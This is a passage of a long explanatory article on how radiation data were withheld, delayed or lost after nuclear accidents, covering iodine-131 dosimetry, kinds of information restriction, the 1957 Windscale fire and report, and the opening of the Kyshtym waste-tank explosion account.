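# Withheld and delayed scientific information after nuclear accidents

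## What is measured after a nuclear accident, and who holds the results

A nuclear accident is a failure at a reactor, a fuel plant or a waste store that damages the installation or lets radioactive material escape. Nobody can see or smell radiation, so nearly everything the public learns comes from instruments, which the plant's operator or the government usually owns. After several accidents since 1957, authorities held back radiation measurements, fallout forecasts, design faults or health records, or pressed scientists not to publish. The best-known cases are the Windscale reactor fire in England and a waste-tank explosion in the Urals (both in 1957), Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). Sometimes officials hid what they knew, but at other times nobody had taken the measurement, or the people who had taken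 it disagreed about what it meant. These situations all look like silence to a family living downwind, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what anyone can find out after an accident, how soon, and from whose records.

### From the reactor to the ground

The danger comes from radionuclides, the radioactive forms of elements, such as iodine-131, caesium-137 and strontium-90. Scientists measure them in becquerels. One becquerel is one decay per second, and the older unit, the curie, is 37 billion becquerels. The becquerel is so small that releases from whole accidents are given in terabecquerels (trillions) or petabecquerels (thousands of trillions). *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, a study of people who were children at the time of the Windscale accident, puts its iodine-131 release at 1,800 terabecquerels, or about 49,000 curies. *Preemptive iodide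 treatment in the event of a nuclear disaster* (Cramon, Holm and Berg, 2025) gives about 1,760 petabecquerels for Chernobyl, nearly a thousand times as much.

The source term is how much of each radionuclide an accident released, and when. Analysts can estimate it from conditions inside the plant, using the fuel inventory, pressures, temperatures and venting times, all of which the operator holds. They can also take readings from air and soil outside the plant and run a weather model backwards to find the release that would produce them. UNSCEAR, the United Nations scientific committee that assesses the effects of radiation, prefers the second method for judging people's exposure, because the first depends on assumptions about conditions in the wrecked reactors. Both methods take time, so an official who declines to state a source term in the first week may not have one yet. The results are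 also inexact. UNSCEAR's 2020 report on Fukushima still put the iodine-131 release between 100 and 500 petabecquerels, and researchers had differed more widely over the timing than over the total.

Wind and rain determine where the released material lands. On 15 March 2011 the Fukushima plume shifted from the south to the north-west, where rain and perhaps snow brought down the heavy caesium deposits later found north-west of the plant. State weather services and nuclear agencies generally run the models that produce dispersion forecasts, which are maps of where wind and rain will carry released material. Without a source term, an estimate of what was released, these maps can show direction but not amount. Even reconstructions made later are imprecise. UNSCEAR found that their estimates of caesium on the ground at any one location in Japan were generally within a factor of ten of the measured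 value.

Measurements on the ground are better evidence, where they exist. In Fukushima Prefecture, most of the automatic monitoring posts lost power or communications, so crews used hand-held meters and instruments in cars. Air samples from the first days were even scarcer. For its first report, in 2013, UNSCEAR relied mostly on published work and on information officially supplied by the Japanese government, the plant's operator TEPCO and international organisations. An expert assessment (a judgement by qualified scientists on an accident's cause, size or health effects) can therefore depend on data from the affected country even when an outside body produces it.

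That dependence has since lessened somewhat. The US Departments of Defense and Energy had taken samples to protect some 70,000 people connected with American forces in Japan, and their data include hourly air concentrations at five places over two months. These measurements were independent, because the people who made them answered to neither the operator nor the responsible government. Other scientists went back to the filter tapes of ordinary air-pollution stations and recovered caesium readings for 101 locations, but iodine-131 readings for only four. Others measured iodine-129, which lasts for millions of years, in nearly 1,000 soil samples and used it to work out how much iodine-131 had fallen there. Physical traces like these can remain available even if the power fails or a ministry withholds its data. But analysing them took years, and the people who breathed the plume needed the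 results the week they were exposed.

### Iodine-131 and the price of a late warning

Dose is the radiation a person receives, weighted for its effect on the body and measured in sieverts. Many thyroid studies use the gray, the unit for dose before weighting. For iodine-131 in the thyroid, one gray counts as one sievert.

The thyroid, a gland in the neck, collects iodine to make hormones, and it takes up radioactive iodine as readily as ordinary iodine. Within 24 hours, it absorbs roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the iodine a person takes in, according to the review *Characteristics of exposure to radioactive iodine during a nuclear incident*. Most of the radioactive iodine comes from fresh milk. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and some of it passes into their milk (Drozdovitch, 2021, *Radiation Exposure to the Thyroid After the Chernobyl Accident*). Children receive the highest thyroid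 doses because they have smaller glands and tend to drink more milk. In the Gomel region of Belarus, which was the most contaminated, the average thyroid dose was 0.75 gray for one-year-olds and 0.15 gray for adults.

*LARCalc, a tool to estimate sex- and age-specific lifetime attributable risk* describes a calculator for populations exposed to fallout and gives values for estimating how much iodine-131 passes from pasture into milk. If 100,000 becquerels land on each square metre of pasture, the grass catches a tenth, or 10,000. Each litre of milk then contains about 2,700 becquerels, which falls to about 2,000 after the three and a half days that the tool allows between milking and drinking.

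Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8.02 days, so the share left after *t* days is ½ raised to the power *t*/8.02. It disappears faster from grass because weather removes some of it and new growth dilutes the rest. *LARCalc* uses a half-life of 3.5 days for the amount on pasture, including radioactive decay.

| Days after the fallout | Left after radioactive decay alone | Left on pasture |
|---|---|---|
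| 8 | 50% | 21% |
| 16 | 25% | 4% |
| 32 | 6% | 0.2% |

The last column also shows roughly how much exposure can still be prevented after a delay, because when a quantity halves at a steady rate, the fraction still present equals the fraction of the total exposure still to come. After a single fall of iodine, a milk ban on the first day prevents nearly all of the dose from milk, a ban on day 8 prevents about a fifth, and a ban on day 16 prevents very little. Real accidents are more complicated. Chernobyl released material for ten days, and each new deposit added fresh iodine. After two months, as Drozdovitch notes, the iodine had become negligible. A dairy can also reduce the dose fairly cheaply by turning the milk into powder and storing it for 32 days, by which time 94 per cent of the iodine has decayed.

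Iodine tablets have to be taken within a shorter time. A large dose of ordinary iodine fills the thyroid and keeps radioactive iodine out, provided it gets there first. Cramon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 milligrams of potassium iodide blocked 98 per cent of the uptake when volunteers took it together with the radioactive iodine, and 60 per cent when they took it three hours later. The World Health Organization's *Iodine thyroid blocking* (2017) gives the best period as from 24 hours before exposure to two hours after it begins, and accepts tablets up to eight hours after. It warns that a first tablet more than 24 hours after exposure may do more harm than good, because it keeps the radioactive iodine already in the thyroid from leaving. WHO rates the evidence that tablets prevent disease in an actual accident as very low in quality, since nobody can run a trial during one,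 but the uptake experiments leave little doubt about the timing.

Caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years, so a farmer can still use a soil map of caesium published a year late to see which field to avoid. How much harm a delay does depends on which radionuclide the paper covers.

### Why the health question needs early records

Because iodine-131 has an eight-day half-life, technicians have only a short time to measure it by holding a detector to a child's neck. After two months, there is nothing left in the thyroid to detect. Soviet teams made about 400,000 of these direct measurements by the end of June 1986. In Fukushima, screeners checked only 1,080 children in March 2011, too few to show how doses varied by place and age, according to *Estimation of children’s thyroid equivalent doses in 16 municipalities*.

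Where measurements are missing, researchers reconstruct doses from interviews about where people were and what they drank, combined with models of the fallout. Drozdovitch gives the typical uncertainty as a geometric standard deviation of 1.6 for measured doses and 2.6 for modelled ones, which means that a measured dose is probably right to within a factor of about 2.5 either way, and a modelled dose to within about 6.5. Reconstructed doses can still be close to measured ones. *Reconstruction of residents' thyroid equivalent doses from internal radionuclides* combined 896 records of Fukushima children's movements with simulated plumes and, after correcting for sheltering and for the lower iodine uptake of Japanese people, came close to the doses from direct measurement. The median dose for one-year-olds ranged from 0.6 to 16 millisieverts, depending on the municipality and the evacuation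 route.

Doses matter because a doctor generally can't tell from one tumour whether radiation caused it. Investigators have to check whether cancer is more common among people with higher doses, and they have to wait for cancers to appear. Based on Chernobyl, the *Meeting report* of an expert symposium in Fukushima put the earliest rise in thyroid cancer at four to five years after exposure. Studies of people exposed to Chernobyl's fallout as children found that each gray raised the odds of thyroid cancer by between 136 and 840 per cent. If the effect shrinks in proportion to dose, 10 millisieverts would raise the odds by between 1 and 8 per cent, which the ordinary variation in a rare disease could easily hide. At doses that low, publishing all the data might still not show whether radiation had caused any cancers.

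A cancer register gives the cancer rate before an accident, for comparison with later counts. Without it, those counts are hard to interpret. Screening makes this harder, because many people have small thyroid cancers that would never trouble them, and ultrasound finds these. In South Korea, wider use of ultrasound dramatically increased recorded thyroid cancer, while deaths hardly changed. For this reason, an expert group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer advised against screening whole populations after an accident (Togawa, Ahn and colleagues, 2018, *Long-term strategies for thyroid health monitoring after nuclear accidents*). It favoured offering checks to people who received high doses in childhood, and it wanted cancer registration in place near nuclear sites before any accident and dose monitoring immediately afterwards. In Fukushima, screening of about 300,000 young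 people had found 265 confirmed or suspected thyroid cancers by June 2021, many more than expected from the national register. Screening alone could produce such an excess, but so could radiation, and individual doses are the best means of distinguishing between them.

Different organisations hold the health records of nuclear workers and residents. Japanese nuclear facilities report their workers' doses to a central register, which *Life-style and Other Characteristics of Radiation Workers at Nuclear Facilities in Japan* dates to 1978, with records going back to 1957. *Study Protocol for the Fukushima Health Management Survey* describes the survey of Fukushima's residents, which the prefectural government commissioned and a centre at the prefecture's medical university runs. When separate offices hold doses and diagnoses, the records must be linked before anyone can study how the two are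 related. Kimura‐Tsuchiya, Nagao and colleagues (2025), in *Merging of the Fukushima Health Management Survey With the National and Local Cancer Registry*, were still using such links to refine the count of cases nearly fourteen years after the accident.

### Six things that pass for a cover-up

People use the word "cover-up" for at least six different things, and they leave different traces.

Classification means that an authority has made a document secret by law or by order. The document itself usually shows this with a stamp, a date, a distribution list and, later, a declassification record. The motive is harder to establish. Plants that made material for weapons kept most of their papers secret long before anything went wrong, so a stamp alone doesn't show that anyone meant to hide an accident. Secrecy imposed after an accident on facts of no military use, such as iodine readings in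 milk, is much stronger evidence of that intent.

To show that a result was delayed, an investigator needs to know when it was fit to use, when the public got it, and roughly how long honest checking takes. Laboratories rightly repeat odd readings, so spending three days on a second count of a soil sample is ordinary care. Holding finished milk readings for three days until a minister approves them is not, and the table above gives a fair idea of the harm this does.

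Partial release is the publication of a summary or selection while the full report or data stay closed. Readers can judge its effect only by comparing the published version with the full one, so such cases often remain unresolved until an archive opens. Every summary leaves things out, so what matters is whether the omissions are consistently one-sided, for instance if every missing paragraph concerns the fault of the body that did the editing.

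Pressure on scientists often happens in conversation, so the evidence tends to be limited to successive drafts, the matching testimony of several people, and any letters or emails. Even good evidence can leave room for argument. *Demonstrating the undermining of science and health policy*, by Tsuda and colleagues, says that a WHO draft on Fukushima put infants' thyroid doses in the worst-affected areas at 300 to 1,000 millisieverts, that Japan's health ministry demanded a revision, and that WHO then published 100 to 200. If so, a government tried to change a scientific estimate, but judging whether it distorted the science would require the ministry's stated reasons and WHO's working papers. Estimates also fall for good reasons; UNSCEAR later found that some of its own early dose estimates for the public had been too high. The same article criticizes SHAMISEN, a European project on lessons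 from past accidents, for advising against mass screening. *Response to Tsuda et al*, by the project's researchers, disputes some of the article's arguments.

When data were not collected, the gap in the record does not show why. An investigator has to find out what instruments, staff, fuel and open roads were available at the time. If a tsunami disabled the monitoring posts, the gap is a misfortune. Working detectors that were left in storage suggest poor planning, and a written order to stop measuring would be suppression.

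The last category is failure to pass data on, when one office has a result but it doesn't reach the office that needs it. This can happen without anyone intending it. Transmission logs, fax receipts and the papers the recipient had on hand when making the decision can establish that it happened.

"Information restriction" is a useful general term for any act by which an authority stops, delays or narrows the release of scientific information. It covers classification, partial release, pressure on scientists and deliberate delay, but not a gap in collection or a lost message unless somebody ordered it. An accidental delay can become a restriction. For example, a map may sit unread in a ministry for two days because no one forwarded it, and on the third day an official may read it and decide to delay its release. The log accounts for the first two days, but an investigator needs meeting minutes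 or a witness to establish what happened on the third.

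## Windscale, 1957: a full report withheld and a shorter one published

Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast of north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's atomic bombs. Secrecy was routine there, so the handling of the October 1957 fire is hard to judge. The government published a fair amount about the fire within a month, and its scientists published more within a year. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report of the official inquiry, which nobody outside government could read until January 1988.

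### A fire in the graphite

The plant's two reactors, known as piles, were large blocks of graphite with channels running through them for cartridges of uranium. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, and the air went straight up a 400-foot chimney. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research laboratory, began working out what a fire in a pile would do. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the chairman of the design committee told him, "Two tons of air go up chimney every second. Can't filter that." Price's superiors took his concern more seriously, but by then the builders had got so far with the chimneys that they had to put the filters at the top.

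Graphite slows down the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going and stores some of the energy they lose, known as Wigner energy. If this energy builds up, it distorts the graphite, so the operators released it from time to time. They turned off the cooling air, let the chain reaction warm the pile at low power, and then stopped the reaction while the graphite went on giving out heat for several days. Sometimes one warming did not release all the energy and they warmed the pile again, as they did on 8 October 1957, during the eighth such release at Windscale. Some of the cartridges failed and began to burn, and on the afternoon of 10 October the staff discovered that the pile was on fire.

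Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, looked through inspection holes in the roof of the pile and judged that about 120 fuel channels were on fire. Workers tried to push the burning cartridges out with steel rods. Carbon dioxide had little effect. On the morning of 11 October they turned to water, which they knew might cause an explosion. The fire went out when Tuohy also switched off the fans.

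The filters did not prevent two large releases of radioactive material. The main danger was iodine-131 in milk. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that ran Windscale, first stopped milk from 17 farms and later from about 200 square miles. It lifted the last restrictions on 23 November, when almost no iodine can have remained on the grass. Farmers poured the milk away, and the Authority paid £60,000 for it. Devanney, a writer on nuclear power, draws on Lorna Arnold's history of the accident and says that officials considered storing the milk as butter or cheese but rejected the idea because of how it would look.

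### What the neighbours heard

When Tuohy was called in, he told his wife and children to stay indoors and keep the windows closed, but his neighbours received no such advice. According to the account Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, later gave the House of Lords (Hansard, 1957), the plant sent out vans to measure radioactivity in the district as soon as it knew of the trouble. Early on Friday 11 October it warned the chief constable, who set up an office in the factory and planned to bring in buses in case people had to leave. The managers concluded from the vans' readings that they had no reason to warn the public.

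An MP named Anderson, who had been to the area, asked Macmillan on 12 November why the public had waited almost 24 hours for a warning. According to Hansard, Macmillan replied that nobody had informed the public or the schools directly, because radioactivity "in the air or on the ground" had never approached a dangerous level. That may well have been true, but the danger was in the milk, which his answer left out. Anderson then asked whether the local managers had needed permission from the Authority's headquarters to say anything. Macmillan said he would need notice of that question.

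The weakness in the official account is that the managers could not yet know that night how things would turn out, though nothing here suggests that anyone hid a dangerous reading. Mills himself said that in the early stages nobody could tell what kind of contamination they had or how much worse it might get, which was why the plant ordered its workers to wear face masks for nearly an hour. Managers who thought the uncertainty justified masks for workers could also have told people living nearby to shut their windows. They chose to wait, and the Authority later admitted that its arrangements with local bodies had not been entirely satisfactory.

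Some of what the public heard later was confused. In the same Lords debate, one peer feared that cattle from the area had carried strontium-90 to Devon. Viscount Hailsham, a senior minister, replied that the danger was iodine, which decayed so quickly that the milk was dangerous for only 24 hours after a cow last ate contaminated grass. Mills then gave the House the correct half-life of eight days. Hailsham had nothing to gain from the mistake and seems to have been trying to calm the farmers.

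### Two accounts of one inquiry

The Authority appointed a committee on 15 October under Sir William Penney, who led its weapons work. According to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017), a journal's reprint of the committee's report, the committee sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people, examined 73 technical exhibits and reported on 26 October. Macmillan told the Commons on 29 October that the report had reached him only that morning. He published a White Paper, a government statement to Parliament, on 8 November, and said that Penney's committee had itself prepared the "less technical version" in it.

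The two documents largely agree on the cause of the fire. The committee found that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too rapidly, and the White Paper reported this. The full report was more tentative about what happened next. The committee thought it by far the most likely that the heat had burst one or more uranium cartridges, but could not entirely reject the possibility that a cartridge of lithium and magnesium, used to make tritium (a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons), had failed first. When Mills summarised the findings for the Lords, he said simply that the heating had caused cartridges to fail and that their contents had slowly oxidised.

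The two reports differed more in their treatment of the staff. Penney's committee called the response to the fire "prompt and efficient", praised the devotion to duty of everyone concerned, and strongly criticised the plant's equipment and organisation. In his introduction to the White Paper, Macmillan passed on the Authority's summary, which attributed the accident partly to inadequate instruments and partly to "faults of judgment by the operating staff", and attributed those faults to weak organisation. A careful reader could see that the Authority was accepting some of the blame. Newspapers looked for individuals to blame, and at least one named a man who had been absent throughout.

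Penney, as well as Macmillan, found fault with the operators. When an interviewer asked him that November whether man or gear had failed, he replied, "It was both" (Reuters, 1957). His finding about the second heating was already a criticism of whoever had ordered it, but the White Paper left out the detail readers needed to judge how far that criticism was justified. David Mosey, who worked in nuclear safety in Canada and later studied the accident, pointed out that the man in charge of the heating, a tricky operation, had no formal written guidance except a memo of less than a hundred words. Lorna Arnold, the Authority's own historian, sided firmly with the operators in the official history, *Windscale 1957* (1992). She called the fire "an accident waiting to happen" and thought the government had publicly blamed men who had behaved with outstanding courage.

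In an interview with Barnaby (1998), *No stranger to fall-out*, Arnold recalled that a well-known man had pressed her to remove the passage about unfairness to the workers. She said it was the only time anyone had pressured her to cut anything, and she kept the passage. She did not name the man, so there is only her word for it, but she had no obvious reason to invent the story.

Peers who had seen only the White Paper admired it. In the debate of 21 November, recorded in Hansard, Viscount Stonehaven called it exemplary and found no attempt at "whitewashing", but he could not compare it with the original. He was partly right. Nuclear Engineering International compared the two after 1988 and judged that the White Paper had summarised the findings on the cause faithfully, but also called it an expurgated version that stressed that such an accident could not happen in the new reactors. The White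 Paper mainly softened the criticism and gave less sense of how dangerous the night had been. The original report by Penney's committee describes the glow at the back of the pile through the evening of 10 October, with yellow flames by eight o'clock and blue flames half an hour later.

### Why Macmillan kept the report closed

Macmillan explained in the White Paper why he would not publish the full report. He said that it was "a technical document dealing with the design and operation of a defence installation", that it assumed considerable knowledge of that particular pile, and that publishing it would not be in the national interest.

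Macmillan's private reason for withholding the report was that it might damage a nuclear agreement with the United States. Britain had helped to build the first atomic bombs, but the Americans had ended the partnership in 1946. In October 1957 Macmillan was close to restoring it, which required the consent of Congress. The Sellafield engineer Daxue Sun quotes what Macmillan wrote about Penney's report: publishing it to the world, and especially to the Americans, "might put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree". Arnold found Macmillan's copy in the Downing Street files. A private secretary had attached a note saying that it was technical and that the prime minister would not want to read it, but Macmillan had written on every page in red ink. Richard Wakeford, who edited the journal that reprinted the report, also says in IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the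 first serious nuclear accidents* that the failings Penney had identified so clearly could have lost Britain the agreement.

Macmillan also worried about opinion at home. He thought that the report had "been prepared with scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", and that it was critical enough of the Authority to shake public confidence in the whole nuclear programme. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a radio news item, says that he ordered the rewriting after officials warned him of this. He may have had both fears, and the evidence gives no good way to tell which mattered more.

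The public reasons could still have been true. Windscale was a defence installation, and a report that discussed tritium cartridges involved real weapons secrets. But two facts suggest that protecting those secrets was not the main motive. The Authority, which had the most secrets to lose, wanted the government to publish the report in full. And Macmillan withheld it even from Sir Christopher Hinton, who was unlikely to be a security risk, since he had been one of the three men at the head of the nuclear programme. Hinton now ran the electricity industry, which was about to depend on reactors. Macmillan could have cut the passages on weapons and published the rest, but the rest included criticism of the Authority that he could not risk letting Congress read.

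The diplomatic reason for withholding the report also ended quickly, when Britain and the United States signed their agreement in 1958. The report stayed closed for another thirty years, apparently because nobody in government had a reason to release it before the law required. As the legal deadline approached, Arnold persuaded the government to release the report and the related papers together rather than a few at a time.

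On 25 January 1988, the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told the Commons that the newly opened papers held nothing new on the causes or effects of the fire. He added that there had been four White Papers within a year of it and about 70 published reports in all (Hansard, 1988). He had a point about the physics, but the papers did contain new evidence of how the government had behaved, which his statement did not address. He also refused to describe, even in general terms, the few papers the government was still withholding. The 234-page transcript of the witnesses' evidence came out after the report, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*. Downing Street's nine-page file from 1987 on how to handle the release stayed closed until 2016, as the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Release of 30 year old records about the Windscale fire in 1957* (2016) shows.

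Withholding the full report did the government some harm. There were rumours in 1957 that Windscale had been running a secret experiment when the fire broke out, and one MP put this to Macmillan in the Commons. Macmillan denied it, and so did the White Paper, but people who already suspected a cover-up could discount both denials. Penney's committee had looked for signs of unauthorised experiments and found none, so the report Macmillan withheld supported his denial.

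It is harder to say whether the neighbours lost faith at the time. Anderson told the Commons on 29 October that people in West Cumberland had no confidence in the inquiry. Another local MP objected that local people were neither stupid nor alarmist. Lord Rea, who lived close to the plant, described calm farmers and one pensioner who did not dare to cut a cabbage. Gethin Davey, the general manager, had given talks in the district for years, and he went round again after the fire to answer questions from miners and farmers. Windscale's chief medical officer joked to Arnold that alarm about the accident increased closer to London. Most of these accounts come from people who wanted the plant to succeed. The strongest evidence of lasting distrust dates from thirty years later, when Cumbrian sheep farmers had to decide whether to believe official scientists about the fallout from Chernobyl.

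### "All the people who really are the experts"

Several MPs wanted an inquiry by people other than Penney's committee. The committee had no members from the branch of the Authority that ran Windscale, but Penney himself was the customer for its plutonium, and two others were consultants to the Authority. Hansard records that on 29 October Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the Opposition, asked Macmillan either to publish the report or to set up a further and independent inquiry. Macmillan said he would consider it, and added that he also wanted to preserve the reputation of Britain's scientists.

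Harold Davies, another MP, raised the matter again on 8 November and asked for a completely independent committee of scientists who could give the public the facts after any future accident. According to Hansard, Macmillan replied that the difficulty was that "all the people who really are the experts in this" worked in one way or another for the Atomic Energy Authority.

Macmillan's answer that no outsider was qualified to sit on the inquiry was roughly true in 1957. The state had built Britain's entire industry in twelve years, largely in secret, and had employed nearly everyone who learned how it worked. Most of the outsiders who understood large graphite piles were American, and Macmillan especially did not want to consult them. But his answer is a better argument for publishing the report than for withholding it, because if outsiders can't sit on the inquiry, the remaining check is to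 let them read its report. An industrial chemist who had never seen a pile could still have followed an argument about overheated uranium and asked why so few thermometers were in the right places.

Macmillan did bring in some outsiders. The Medical Research Council appointed its own committee to review the health question, but it had to rely largely on the Authority's own readings. Sir Alexander Fleck, chairman of the chemical company ICI, led three more committees on the lessons of the accident. Hansard (1958) records that on 3 July 1958 the government published Fleck's final technical report, which included advice on carrying out a Wigner release safely in the second pile. The government was therefore willing after all to publish technical information about a defence installation, within nine months of the accident.

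### Polonium-210

The burning pile held polonium-210, which Britain used in the triggers of its atomic bombs, as well as uranium, plutonium and tritium. Polonium is dangerous mainly to people who breathe it in or swallow it. The first official estimate of how many cancers the fire had caused, published in 1983, some 25 years later, left it out. The publication record suggests a less sinister reason for the omission than concealment, even though polonium was a secret weapons material.

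Harwell's scientists looked for polonium soon after the fire. Stations across Europe were already drawing air through filters to monitor pollution, and Harwell collected many of these filters and measured the iodine-131, caesium-137 and polonium-210 on them. It did this for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that happened to be under way. *Measurements of the radioactivity of the cloud from the accident at Windscale* (2020) reprints the results, which Harwell issued as a memorandum in 1961. Some had come out before that. When an MP asked in 1988 for the first official mention of polonium, ministers named two papers of 1958, one of them in *Nature*, as Hansard shows. The other was a paper for a United Nations conference in Geneva by Dunster, Howells and Templeton (1958), in *District Surveys following the Windscale Incident, October 1957*, which also described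 in detail the monitoring that had led to the milk ban. (The Soviet government, by contrast, had announced nothing about the explosion in the Urals that same autumn.)

If the first official mention of polonium came in 1958, less than a year after the White Paper of November 1957, then the White Paper did not mention it. According to Mills's summary, the paper's medical annex treated the iodine in milk as the only substance that really mattered. The committee may not have known about the polonium, or it may have withheld the information because polonium was used in weapons.

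The longer gap began after the polonium figures were in print. In February 1983 the National Radiological Protection Board, the public body that advised on radiation, published its estimate without polonium. Press reports pointed out the omission within weeks, and in March a minister told the Commons that the Board was looking at the estimate again. He added that the release had been public knowledge since 1958, when one British and one Dutch measurement had appeared (Hansard 1983). By 1983 the facts were available in a journal, a thick set of conference proceedings and a laboratory memorandum that few people can have read. Secrecy may still have played an indirect part, because scientists who did not know that the pile had been making polonium had little reason to look for it. But the Board's omission looks much more like a failure to pass data on than a decision to suppress it.

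### From no harm to 240 cancers

In 1957 the Medical Research Council's committee thought it "in the highest degree unlikely" that the fire had harmed anyone's health. But in 1983 the Board estimated that, besides deaths from thyroid cancer, seven more people in Britain could have died of other cancers or of hereditary disease, according to *Cancer link to reactor accident* (1983), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Bellona, an environmental campaign group, gives the Board's figures as 32 deaths and at least 260 cases of cancer.

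The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The 1957 committee asked whether any particular person was likely to fall ill. The Board took the small dose to each person, assumed that risk is proportional to dose however small the dose, and multiplied the risk by a population of tens of millions. This method can give an estimate of dozens of deaths even when the risk to each person is very small. The minister who answered for the government in 1983 said the average dose from polonium was about equal to a week of natural background radiation. He called the Board's estimates highly theoretical and said there was no evidence that anyone in Britain had died. Both statements were fair, although nobody could have found such evidence even if the estimate was exactly right.

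The next revision came from Garland and Wakeford (2007), who combined the old measurements with a new analysis of the winds in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*. They found that the pile had released material from mid-afternoon on 10 October until noon the next day, with one peak during the evening and early hours and another after six in the morning. The plume seemed to have reached further east than earlier researchers had accepted, so Garland and Wakeford raised the estimates of the release. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007), which passed on a newspaper story, said that the fire had released twice as much as people had believed, but Garland and Wakeford considered their own totals for iodine, caesium and polonium reliable only to within a factor of about two.

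The estimate of cancers rose by much less, from about 200 to about 240. The Irish Times' *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster* describes these as deaths, whereas a news report reprinted in La Gazette Nucléaire describes them as cases. The difference appears to be large, since Bellona gives figures of 32 deaths among 260 cases. The older figure of 200 was lower than the 260 cases that Bellona attributes to the Board, so the estimates have moved in both directions as scientists changed what they counted and how, rather than simply climbing as the files opened.

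Very little of this movement came from the release of the Penney report. Garland and Wakeford explain that the pile had so few instruments that its records contain little information about what escaped. Like earlier researchers, they had to estimate the release from air filters and readings on the ground, and the Authority's scientists had published much of that evidence by 1961. The meteorology was the main new element in 2007. If Macmillan had published the full report in November 1957, people would have argued sooner and better about who was at fault, but a cancer estimate made the following year would probably have been just as rough.

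Counting actual patients can't settle the figure either. Spread over forty years, 240 deaths would be six a year, in a country where cancer killed almost 153,500 people in 2005. Thyroid cancer is rarer, so an increase ought to be easier to detect. Devanney summarises a 2016 study that found a slightly higher rate among Cumbrians who were under 20 at the time of the fire than in the rest of England. But the increase was essentially the same among Cumbrians born between 1959 and 1963, after the iodine had gone.

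Any harm should show most clearly in the men who fought the fire or cleaned up after it. In *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers*, McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues followed 470 of these men for fifty years, to 2007. Their death rate from heart and circulatory disease was 20 per cent above the rate for England and Wales, but only 5 per cent above the rate for north-west England, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their overall death rate was much the same as that of colleagues at the site who were not involved in the fire. However, men with higher recorded doses from the fire died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of men with lower doses, although the true ratio could lie anywhere from 1.05 to 4.5. McGeoghegan and colleagues concluded that the fire had had no measurable effect on the men's health, but acknowledged that the group was too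 small to reveal a small effect. The dose records were also incomplete. Tuohy, who spent the night looking down into the burning pile, had thrown away his radiation badge on the way in so that nobody could tell him he had reached the limit and send him home.

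## The Urals explosion of 1957: an accident reconstructed from ecology papers

On 29 September 1957, a tank of liquid waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Most people call the accident the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town. The Soviet authorities evacuated more than twenty villages without saying why, and did not admit to the accident until 1989. But by 1980, American scientists had worked out roughly where and when it had happened and what had exploded, mainly by reading Soviet research papers about deer, fish and lake water.

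### A tank left without cooling

Extracting plutonium from reactor fuel leaves a liquid so radioactive that its own decay heats it. Mayak stored this liquid in stainless-steel tanks of about 300 cubic metres each, set in concrete-lined trenches and cooled by water running through heat exchangers. *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin, 1995) reports that the design left no way to repair a heat exchanger, so when one failed in 1956 the staff shut it down. The plant's specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling, and nobody tried to restore the cooling for more than a year.

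The water gradually boiled off and left a crust of nitrate and acetate salts. This was dangerous because hot nitrate gives off oxygen and acetate burns in it. Kabakchi and colleagues heated small samples of such mixtures and found that they began to react at about 370 to 385 °C. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes a 2017 account by Akleyev and colleagues, which puts the temperature in the tank at 330 to 350 °C. That is slightly too cool for the salts to have exploded by themselves, which fits Kabakchi and colleagues' explanation that a spark from a faulty instrument set them off.

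The explosion was equal to perhaps 5 to 10 tonnes of TNT. It threw out 70 to 80 tonnes of waste containing about 20 million curies (740 petabecquerels) of radioactivity. About nine-tenths of the radioactivity fell within five kilometres of the explosion. The other 2 million curies rose in a cloud about a kilometre high and drifted north-east, leaving a long strip of contaminated land that Russian scientists call the East Urals Radioactive Trace.

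### Villages emptied without a reason

People in the district saw a bluish-violet glow in the sky that afternoon, and the regional press suggested it was the northern lights, unusually far south. Within days, officials were telling peasants to slaughter their livestock, bury their crops and plough up their land. Thomas Rabl writes on the Environment & Society Portal that the authorities cleared and demolished more than twenty villages, home to over 11,000 people, and never gave a reason. Many residents could guess why, because Mayak had dumped waste in the Techa River from 1949 to 1952 and people downstream had already developed radiation sickness.

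The waste was about a year old, so its iodine-131 had decayed and there was no milk emergency like the one in Cumbria. The main danger was strontium-90, which has a half-life of about 29 years and which people kept consuming in food and water for as long as they stayed. According to Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events*, about 600 people left within seven to ten days, and the total reached about 10,180 only after eighteen months. The last to leave had therefore eaten local food for more than a year. Meanwhile, many small communities kept using local water, and a dairy farm near the Techa stayed open until 1959, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. A plain warning about what not to eat or drink would have reduced people's doses, even in families the government could not yet move.

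According to Russian reports cited by Johnston's Archive, the highest doses were about 0.52 sieverts, with up to 1.5 sieverts to the gut. According to the same reports, doctors saw changes in some people's blood but no acute radiation injuries.

### What the ecologists gave away

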